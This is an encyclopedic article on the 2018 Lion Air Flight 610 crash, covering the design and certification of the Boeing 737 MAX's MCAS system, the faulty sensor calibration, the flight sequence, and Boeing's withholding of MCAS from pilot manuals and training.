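# Lion Air Flight 610 and the failure of the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software

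## How MCAS was designed and certified, 2011 to 2017

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had never told the pilots that MCAS existed.

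In December 2010 Boeing's competitor Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new, more fuel-efficient engines, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an all-new replacement for the 737, but in August 2011 it decided to put new engines on the existing design instead. The resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, uses the CFM LEAP-1B engine, which has a larger fan than the engine on the previous generation, the 737 NG. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted the larger engines farther forward and higher up.

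Boeing also kept the 737's original type certificate, the design approval that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued on 15 December 1967. The FAA added the MAX 8 to it as an amendment on 8 March 2017. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and the parts that the change affects, meet current regulations, while the rest may stay under older ones. After the MAX accidents, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing and the FAA followed the rule as written. But the rule had a gap. Boeing carried over the angle-of-attack sensors from the NG, and no change to the aircraft affected them, so they received no fresh scrutiny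 even though a new function now depended on them.

### Pitch, trim and the stall warning

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the wing stalls, meaning that the air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which swing to line up with the airflow. When the reading on one side comes close to the stall angle, a motor called the stick shaker vibrates the control column on that side. Both pilots feel it because a linkage joins the two columns.

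Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface in front of them, pivots through about 17 degrees. Pilots set, or "trim", the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its attitude with no force on the column. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. At 4 units, the stabilizer is in line with the fuselage. If it is far from the right position, the pilot has to keep pushing or pulling the column to counteract it, and in an extreme case the elevators cannot fully do so.

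Pilots can move the stabilizer with the trim switches, thumb switches on the control wheels that drive its electric motor and override any automatic command. They can also turn a pair of trim wheels by hand. Either of two cutout switches removes power from the motor, after which only the hand wheels work. Pilots learn to use the cutout switches as part of the runaway stabilizer checklist, the procedure for uncommanded stabilizer movement.

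### What MCAS was for

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing found the handling problem during preliminary design. The new engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack and mid-range Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). US rules require the force needed to pull back the column to increase as a maneuver tightens and not to decrease as the aircraft nears a stall, because a lighter column could lead the pilot to pull too far. Test pilots check this in a wind-up turn, a banked turn that they tighten steadily until the load on the aircraft is well above normal.

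Boeing expected the MAX to have trouble meeting those rules. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, gives the fullest public account of Boeing's response. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, a function already on the NG that moves the stabilizer automatically to help hold the aircraft's speed in manual flight. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down as the angle of attack rose, so the pilot had to pull harder, as the rules required. KNKT also gives a commercial reason, which is that the MAX had to handle enough like the NG for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

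JATR concluded that the original purpose of MCAS was mainly to give the aircraft compliant handling at high speed. The panel noted no unsafe conditions when it tried high-speed wind-up turns in Boeing's engineering simulator with MCAS switched off. Boeing also flew wind-up turns to about twice the normal load without the speed trim system, of which MCAS is a part, and found nothing unsafe. People often describe MCAS as an anti-stall system, or as software that kept an unstable aircraft flyable, and the House Transportation Committee (2020) wrote in preliminary findings on the MAX that Boeing developed it "to address stability issues in certain flight conditions". These descriptions overstate the problem MCAS was first meant to solve.

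MCAS did not originate as an anti-stall system, but it is debatable whether the version that entered service was one. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behavior in a stall was unacceptable with the speed trim function alone. JATR thought that the nose-down pitch Boeing's test pilots recorded at the stall probably came from MCAS moving the stabilizer, and it could not rule out that MCAS worked as stall protection. In 2020 US, Canadian and European regulators looked at test flights with MCAS disabled, and the results suggested that the MAX might have met the standards without it. The label mattered for certification because FAA guidance does not accept a stall-identification system that a single failure can set off, and a single failure could set off MCAS.

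### The original logic

As delivered, MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the wing panels that extend for takeoff and landing) were up, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number. The MAX has two flight control computers, and MCAS ran only in the one in charge of that flight. The left computer was in charge after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer took its angle of attack from the vane on its own side, so MCAS depended on one vane on each flight.

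Once active, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the movement depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. In the certified version the maximum was 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. When the angle of attack fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started, so a real high-angle maneuver would have produced only one nose-down movement and its reversal.

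A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabilizer at any time with the trim switches. Doing so also reset the function, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command. A working sensor's reading would normally have dropped by then, but a faulty sensor's could stay high for the whole flight, so each use of the trim switches, however brief, set up another cycle. In its review of the redesigned MAX, FAA (2020) also faulted MCAS for not accounting for the stabilizer's current position. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If a pilot trimmed only part of the way back, the stabilizer would end up further nose-down with every cycle. According to KNKT, two full commands without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

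Pulling the control column back did not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down, and a pilot who knew the older 737s had no reason to expect this. On other 737s, switches connected to each column cut the signal to the trim motor whenever the stabilizer is moving against the pilot's input. MCAS could not have worked with that protection in place, because it was designed to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling up. Boeing therefore modified the switching module on the first officer's column to remove the protection against nose-down trim, but only while MCAS was active.

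### How Boeing rated a failure

Early in a design, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers work out what would happen if it failed or activated when it should not, and rate the severity of the result. That rating determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they must analyze it.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
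|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slight increase in crew workload | No numerical analysis required |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or significant increase in workload | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; crew may not perform tasks accurately or completely | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

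KNKT used these limits in its analysis. The FAA's advisory circular dated from 1988 and had only three classes, with no separate "hazardous" class. An industry working group recommended an update in 2001, but the FAA had still not adopted it, and JATR complained that manufacturers could keep using "geriatric guidance".

In late 2012 Boeing's pilots tested two MCAS failures in a full-motion engineering simulator. In one, MCAS activated without cause and ran to the limit of its authority, which was then 0.6 degrees. The other was equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim. Boeing rated both "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions in which airliners usually fly. It rated unintended activation "hazardous" in a wider envelope that includes rarer maneuvers, such as the wind-up turn. Boeing then factored in the one-in-a-thousand chance that an aircraft would be in that wider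 envelope when the failure happened, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would be enough to meet a requirement of 10⁻⁷. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure is meant to help choose flight-test cases and should not count toward a safety requirement.

The "major" rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. The NTSB lists four assumptions, which Boeing drew from FAA guidance and applied across all its models. The first was that pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a specific procedure. The second was that countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

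The assumptions allowed pilots one second to recognize a failure and three more to react. In those four seconds MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. JATR looked for research behind these times and found none. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also how long test pilots, who know which failure is coming, were instructed to wait before recovering. In a 2013 NASA study that JATR cites, Casner, Geven and Williams found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

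The simulator sessions were also easier than the real failure. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly, without simulating the fault that would cause it to move. In the aircraft, a falsely high angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, but the pilots in the simulator faced none of these. Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to the FAA's human-factors rule for cockpit equipment, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations, but they judged these no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilot would fully correct the trim each time.

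The "major" rating is also why one sensor was acceptable. A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to carry out two stricter analyses. One traces the effects of each component's failure, and the other traces the possible causes of a bad outcome. KNKT believes the first would have exposed the dependence on a single vane. Boeing did study combinations of failures, but for angle of attack it studied only what it considered the worst case, with one sensor dead and the other wrong. It did not examine one wrong sensor by itself or update the study after adding MCAS.

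KNKT checked the choice with a rough calculation. About 250 MAX aircraft had flown perhaps 500,000 hours by the time of the accident, with two sensors each, so one failure meant a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That rate meets the limit for "major" but is ten times the limit for "hazardous". An estimate based on a single failure is unreliable, and the older 737 record suggests a lower rate. It shows 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from sensor faults, in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one in ten million. The vane was reliable, but Boeing misjudged what would happen when one failed.

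### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing changed MCAS after making that judgment. In March 2016, following flight tests, it decided that the aircraft needed more help near the stall at low speed. It raised the limit on a single MCAS command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, tapering to 0.65 degrees at high ones. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its neutral position, so one command could now use more than half of that range. The change also allowed MCAS to operate at the speeds an airliner flies in the minutes after takeoff.

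KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether Boeing repeated the hazard assessment. Its factual chapter, relying on Boeing's documents, says that pilots evaluated the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it only "minor", and that the high-speed case still set the overall rating of "major". Its analysis chapter and formal findings say the simulator tests never went beyond 0.6 degrees. The NTSB reports a re-evaluation by pilots in the simulator but gives no details.

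Boeing based the stabilizer's safety assessment on Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. At best, then, Boeing rechecked the ratings without updating the analysis behind them. None of the three accounts describes anyone simulating a false sensor reading that triggered repeated 2.5-degree commands.

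### What the FAA examined itself

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private organizations. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selects some of its own employees to act for the FAA, for instance in finding that a design complies with a regulation. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and JATR thought the amount of delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed engaged, but it was concerned that the FAA had too few people to do so. Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 staff. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover every Boeing airliner program. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

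The FAA accepted the overall certification plan in 2013 and completed its own certification flight tests in February 2017. At the start it delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the detailed certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. Boeing gave the agency only a summary of the hazard assessment, and submitted it when the aircraft was about to begin FAA flight tests, too late for the agency to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots were in internal Boeing documents, and the descriptions of MCAS were spread over several revised NG documents.

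Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the low-speed extension and described it in a system document, but concealed the wider authority from the FAA group that set pilot training. That concealment later led to a criminal charge. Because Boeing had not updated the stabilizer safety assessment, KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known of the change. KNKT faults Boeing for not submitting the required documentation and the FAA for weak oversight.

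Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The JATR panel considered the two versions different enough for the MAX's to count as new. It also noted that MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, a purpose the regulations were not written for. The panel argued that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have opened a formal issue paper, which would probably have revealed the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevators. This is an informed guess, but engineers could have found the danger with existing methods.

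The FAA's certificate then needed other countries' acceptance. Indonesia's civil aviation authority sent a team to Boeing's plant at Renton, near Seattle, from 3 to 12 April 2017. Boeing's introductory briefings on the aircraft's systems included MCAS. The Indonesians asked for more time and then set nine additional requirements, including some on bilingual placards, ditching and the electrical system. None concerned MCAS. Indonesia validated the aircraft in May 2017.

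## The crash and the Indonesian investigation, October 2018 to October 2019

The aircraft was almost new and had flown 895 hours since Lion Air began operating it in August 2018. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings was older, and an engineer had installed it the day before the crash to fix a different fault. The flight data recorder held 69 hours of data from 19 flights, so KNKT could trace both faults from flight to flight.

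### The replacement sensor

On 26 October 2018, on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia, the captain's airspeed and altitude displays went blank and showed warning flags. The same thing happened on three more flights over the next two days. Engineers ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers, cleared the fault messages and released the aircraft each time. In Manado, rain kept the engineer from checking the wiring, and he suggested having the repair done in Denpasar, on Bali. The displays had most likely failed before the aircraft took off for Denpasar, in which case company procedure required the crew to turn back. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), based on an advance copy of KNKT's report, reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

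The cause was an intermittent break in the wiring of the left angle-of-attack sensor, which cut its signal in the cold. The engineer in Denpasar correctly decided to replace the sensor and ordered a spare.

The spare sensor had come off another airline's 737 in August 2017. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Miramar, Florida, replaced the sensor's eroded vane that autumn. Two devices inside the sensor, called resolvers, each convert the vane's angle into an electrical signal. Replacing the vane frees the resolvers to rotate, so the technician has to set them again. With the vane at zero, each resolver should read 45 degrees.

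The manufacturer's manual named a particular meter for this job but allowed equivalents. Xtra also used a different model, which had a switch marked "relative". In relative mode, the meter subtracts the angle it was showing when someone moved the switch. In December 2018, American investigators and company engineers visited Xtra and tested the effect of this mode on a spare sensor. They set a resolver to 25 degrees and moved the switch, and the display went to about zero. They then turned the resolver until the display read 45, as the manual required, which left it at a true angle of about 70. They set the other resolver using the same meter, and both were then wrong by 25 degrees. The sensor passed because the two resolvers agreed and the final test used the same meter in the same mode.

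The 25 degrees was arbitrary, and the method could hide an error of almost any size. The local FAA office had accepted the meter as equivalent without noticing that Xtra had no written instructions for using it. The evidence against Xtra is circumstantial because searchers found no piece of the sensor in the wreckage. But the recorder shows a difference of about 21 degrees between the left and right sensors from the first takeoff after the replacement. KNKT calls a calibration error at Xtra "most likely" in its analysis but treats the error as established in its list of contributing factors.

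A check in Denpasar should still have caught the error. The engineer did not have the recommended test fixture, so he used an approved alternative, holding the vane at three positions and reading the angle from the stall-warning computer. He told investigators that the result was satisfactory, but he had not recorded the readings, although his company required it. He supplied photographs as proof, but one showed a time before the spare had arrived, and others showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and the NTSB ran the same test on a sensor with a deliberate 33-degree error, the computer showed about −32 degrees when it should have shown within five degrees of zero. An error of 21 degrees would also have failed the test. KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had performed the test properly.

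### The flight to Jakarta

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta late that evening as flight 043, with 182 passengers. A first officer qualified on the MAX was traveling off duty in the cockpit's spare seat. The stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain handed control to his first officer, compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. He had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure, which KNKT thinks helped him.

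After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to trim the nose down. The captain was reaching for the checklist handbook when the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the control column was heavy, and after three automatic trim movements he said it was too heavy to hold. The captain decided this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

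According to KNKT, the captain made the diagnosis, while the third pilot noticed the dive and later helped monitor the flight and the checklists. People have sometimes credited the third pilot with the diagnosis instead. The third pilot also asked whether they should return to Denpasar. The captain continued because none of the three checklists he had run included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

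In the aircraft's log, the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light for the column-feel system had come on. He left out the runaway stabilizer, the use of the cutout switches, and the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the other faults. The switches were back in their normal position after landing, so the engineer could not tell from them that there had been a problem. The captain did mention in an electronic safety report that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". He sent the same text to the duty manager, who was in Saudi Arabia and judged it a routine technical problem. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

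Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft at 02:30. He skipped a required leak test, but the procedures for the reported faults did not include measuring the sensor's angle. The procedure for an AOA DISAGREE alert did, but that alert did not work on this aircraft.

### The accident flight

The captain of Flight 610 was 31 and had about 5,200 hours on the 737. The first officer was 41 and had about 4,300. The captain had the flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the faults in the aircraft's maintenance log.

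The stick shaker on the captain's side started as the nose wheel left the runway, shortly after 06:20 local time. Messages then appeared showing that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return and got no answer. He then asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, but this could not help because the controller's screen showed altitude data sent by the aircraft. The captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps pilots must know by heart, but the first officer did not perform them.

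At 06:22:33 the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS activated. It ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed the nose up and called for the flaps to be extended again. With the flaps out, MCAS could not operate. For the next two and a half minutes the recorder shows further automatic nose-down trim from the ordinary speed trim system, mostly in bursts of one or two seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 5,000 feet.

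The crew then retracted the flaps again, and the recording contains no discussion of it. From 06:25:27 until the end, MCAS issued 26 commands. The captain countered the first 21 with his trim switches over a little more than five minutes. On the second command, for example, MCAS ran for six seconds and left the stabilizer at 4.67 units. The captain trimmed for seven seconds and then for one more, which brought it to 6.27. His switches moved the stabilizer at 0.2 units per second and MCAS moved it at 0.27, so a pilot had to trim for longer than MCAS had in order to reverse its command. The times in KNKT's narrative add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS in this phase and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew. After most of the captain's inputs the stabilizer stood between 5 and 6 units, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

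Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He found it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for it, although it is listed on the handbook's cover. The checklist could not have solved the problem. One step requires the pilots to compare airspeeds once the aircraft is trimmed and stable, a condition MCAS prevented. The checklist also treats a reading as unreliable if it is more than 20 knots from the expected value, and the two pilots' airspeeds differed by only about 15. The controller, who had heard about a flight control problem but no emergency declaration, gave the crew eight heading changes.

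At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming constantly. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the next command began.

| Start of MCAS command | Duration | Stabilizer at the end of the command (units) | First officer's nose-up trim | Recorded pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 1 s, then 4 s | 65 lb |
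| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 lb |

The first of these commands moved the stabilizer 2 units nose down. Reversing it would have taken about ten seconds of nose-up trim, but the first officer trimmed for only one. Over the four commands, MCAS trimmed nose down for a total of 23 seconds and he trimmed nose up for ten. He pulled back on the control column with increasing force, exceeding the 75 pounds that US rules allow a design to require of a pilot briefly using both hands. (KNKT's analysis chapter gives the peak as 103 pounds, not 93.) He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging clear airspace by radio, answered that it was OK. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. A last MCAS command began at 06:31:53, and the recordings ended within two seconds.

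### The simulator sessions

From 3 to 6 December 2018, representatives of KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and Indonesia's civil aviation authority recreated the flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. They had the flight data but not yet the cockpit voice recording, which searchers recovered in January.

The team first observed MCAS working normally, and then the blank displays of the earlier flights. It then flew four cases with a false angle of attack. In the first, the crew left the flaps at the takeoff setting, ran the checklists for the disagreeing instruments and returned to land without significant trouble. The second case was based on flight 043. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS made the aircraft harder to fly, but they could control it as long as they used the trim switches. The runaway stabilizer checklist ended the problem.

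In the third case the crew copied the accident flight, including its radio calls and, toward the end, its short trim inputs. They could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. They also found the radio calls distracting and the airspeed checklist hard to complete. The fourth case tested the forces on the column. One MCAS command required a significant pull, and after two full commands without opposing trim, one participant called the column "too heavy".

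These crews knew what was wrong and what would happen next. The sessions show how the aircraft could be saved, but they give little evidence of how quickly an unprepared crew would work out what to do.

### KNKT's findings and recommendations

KNKT published its final report on 25 October 2019. Euronews (2019) summed up the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in chronological order rather than by how much each contributed.

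Four of the nine factors concern the design: Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, its resulting judgment that a single sensor was acceptable, MCAS's vulnerability to one false input, and the AOA DISAGREE alert that did not work. Two concern documentation: the manuals and training did not cover MCAS, and the crew of flight 043 left the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer checklist out of the log. KNKT also lists two maintenance factors, the faulty calibration in Florida and the doubtful installation test in Denpasar.

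The ninth factor is the accident crew's handling of the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. KNKT attributes this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in training. Instructors had noted that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and failed to identify the right checklist, and that the captain needed to improve his teamwork.

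The report ends with 25 new recommendations, 14 of them to Boeing and the FAA. KNKT asked Boeing to consider how all the alerts a failure sets off would affect pilots, and to design with a larger tolerance so that a wider range of qualified pilots could cope. It asked the FAA to review how much the agency delegates and how manufacturers tell it about design changes, and to work with other regulators on checking assumptions about crew behavior. It recommended that Xtra adopt written procedures and training for substitute test equipment. It also asked Lion Air to improve its handling of hazard reports, and the airline's maintenance company to make engineers record test values.

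### The dispute over the pilots

In September 2019 the journalist and former professional pilot William Langewiesche argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that poor airmanship was the decisive failure. He wrote that the pilots faced a kind of runaway trim, and that a competent crew would have switched off the trim motor. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in a letter to the magazine. He had experienced the failure in a simulator, and he wrote that it first appeared as a confusing problem with airspeed and altitude, which masked what MCAS was doing, and did not look like a classic runaway stabilizer.

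The NTSB's report of 19 September 2019, issued after a second MAX had crashed in Ethiopia, supports Sullenberger on this point. In a passage quoted by Aerospace America, the NTSB found that the combination of alerts "did not trigger the accident pilots to immediately perform" the right procedure. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included reassessing the MAX with all the alerts taken into account, doing the same for other airliners, developing better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and requiring cockpit systems that help crews identify the underlying failure. However, the NTSB stated that its report "does not analyze the actions of the pilots", so the report does not settle Langewiesche's charge.

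Flight 043 is the best evidence for Langewiesche's argument. A crew from the same airline, flying the same aircraft with the same fault and no knowledge of MCAS, used the cutout switches. The captain of flight 610 also had time to use them. He handed over control more than eight minutes after the first MCAS command, and he had the aircraft under control for most of that time.

But the failure on flight 043 was also far from what Boeing had assumed. The crew took three minutes and 40 seconds, and went through 12 MCAS activations, before they used the switches, even though they had a third pilot in the cockpit and a briefing about the new sensor. According to KNKT, recognition was slow partly because a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped by itself or when the pilots used the trim switches, and then paused for five seconds. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound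 of the turning trim wheels. Lion Air's pilots had learned the runaway stabilizer procedure on the older 737, but their conversion training for the MAX did not repeat it.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots trimming away the unwanted movement, not on the checklist. The captain of flight 610 did this 21 times, and MCAS kept reactivating. The malfunction was manageable, but it became fatal because he did not pass on what he was doing and the first officer made only short trim inputs. Langewiesche was therefore right that the crew could have saved the aircraft, but wrong to treat that as the decisive point. Boeing had classed the failure as "major" because it expected crews to deal with it in seconds, and neither of the two Lion Air crews did.

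## What Boeing withheld, and the prosecution, 2016 to 2026

Neither Lion Air crew could have looked up MCAS, because Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe it. The fullest accounts of why are the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 and the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, from September 2020. Boeing accepted the statement of facts as true and promised not to contradict it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, for which investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgments are harsher than the prosecutors', but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and documents.

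### Avoiding the simulator

Before US airlines could fly the MAX, an FAA office called the Aircraft Evaluation Group had to decide how much extra training a 737 NG pilot needed. Training levels run from A, the lightest, to E. Generally, Level B is a computer course that a pilot can finish anywhere in a few hours, and Level D requires time in a full-flight simulator.

Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than Level B training. The House committee found that under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

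Concern about training requirements influenced both the plane's design and how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 an engineer proposed displaying a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have led to simulator training. The minutes of a Boeing meeting that June recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as "a new function" could bring "a greater certification and training impact". The staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency.

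Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective" and that the decision belonged to the FAA. Boeing could properly design an aircraft to need little retraining, but it announced in July 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA had even provisionally decided. In 2015 the FAA's training specialists still thought that several new systems, not including MCAS, would require a simulator course. They provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, and the FAA expected the course to take about two hours.

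Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, led the team that dealt with these specialists. In March 2017 he wrote to colleagues that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. That June he talked one airline out of simulator training it was considering. Bloomberg reported in January 2020 that the airline was Lion Air. Boeing reversed its position that month and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

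### Leaving MCAS out of the manuals

In June 2015 Boeing told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. On 30 March 2016 the MAX program's leaders approved the stronger, low-speed version. Hours later Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

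Forkner's later messages suggest that he did not know about the redesign either. According to the statement of facts in the Justice Department's agreement, he discovered it on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague on his team that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me", and then "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them. People often leave out "unknowingly" when they quote Forkner's message, but the exchange is evidence that he had been mistaken until then. The offense Boeing admitted consists of what he and his colleague did afterwards.

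A senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS worked outside wind-up turns. When an FAA training specialist asked about the simulator session, Forkner did not mention this. On 17 November the specialists sent Boeing a draft of the report that determines what airline manuals and training for the MAX must cover. Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from it, saying the system was "outside normal operating envelope", and reminded them in January 2017. They took it out and published the report in July with a Level B training requirement. The FAA's certification staff knew about MCAS's wider speed range, but they worked in a separate part of the agency, and the information did not reach the training specialists.

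Boeing continued to defend the omission after the Lion Air crash. In January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that its reasons were still "valid" and that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". It argued that pilots already had a procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement and did not need to know the cause. The crew of Flight 043 did eventually stop MCAS with the existing checklist, which lends this argument some support. But Boeing had originally given the FAA a different reason, that no airline pilot would encounter MCAS in normal flying, and that had stopped being true in March 2016.

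### The ten-second test and other internal warnings

An internal Boeing email of 1 November 2012 described a simulator test in which MCAS activated without cause. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, rather than the four that Boeing's hazard ratings assumed, and "found this catastrophic". The House committee found the result in at least six versions of Boeing's internal requirements document for MCAS, dated from 2015 to 2018, including the version of 30 March 2016, which accompanied the increase in MCAS's power. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency, the airlines or their pilots. Teal said he had not known of it when he approved the redesign.

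Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to. The committee agreed that no rule did, but argued that there should be one. The pilot's slow response was a reason to test more pilots, particularly once MCAS could move the stabilizer four times as far. However, a single response does not show how long a typical pilot would take, and Boeing's other 2012 trials supported a milder rating.

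Boeing's engineers also raised the other main weaknesses. In December 2015 one of them, who also held FAA authority, asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016, after MCAS worked against the pilot's trimming on a test flight, the same engineer asked for a formal review. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A further reply dismissed repeated activation as a safety issue, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", much as happened on Flight 610. In its defense, Boeing says its experts considered the problem and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. The engineer with FAA authority did not take these concerns to the agency.

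### The AOA DISAGREE alert

The AOA DISAGREE alert should appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It had been standard on new 737s since 2006. On the MAX it worked only if the aircraft had an optional dial showing the angle of attack. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the crash had the dial, and Lion Air had not bought it.

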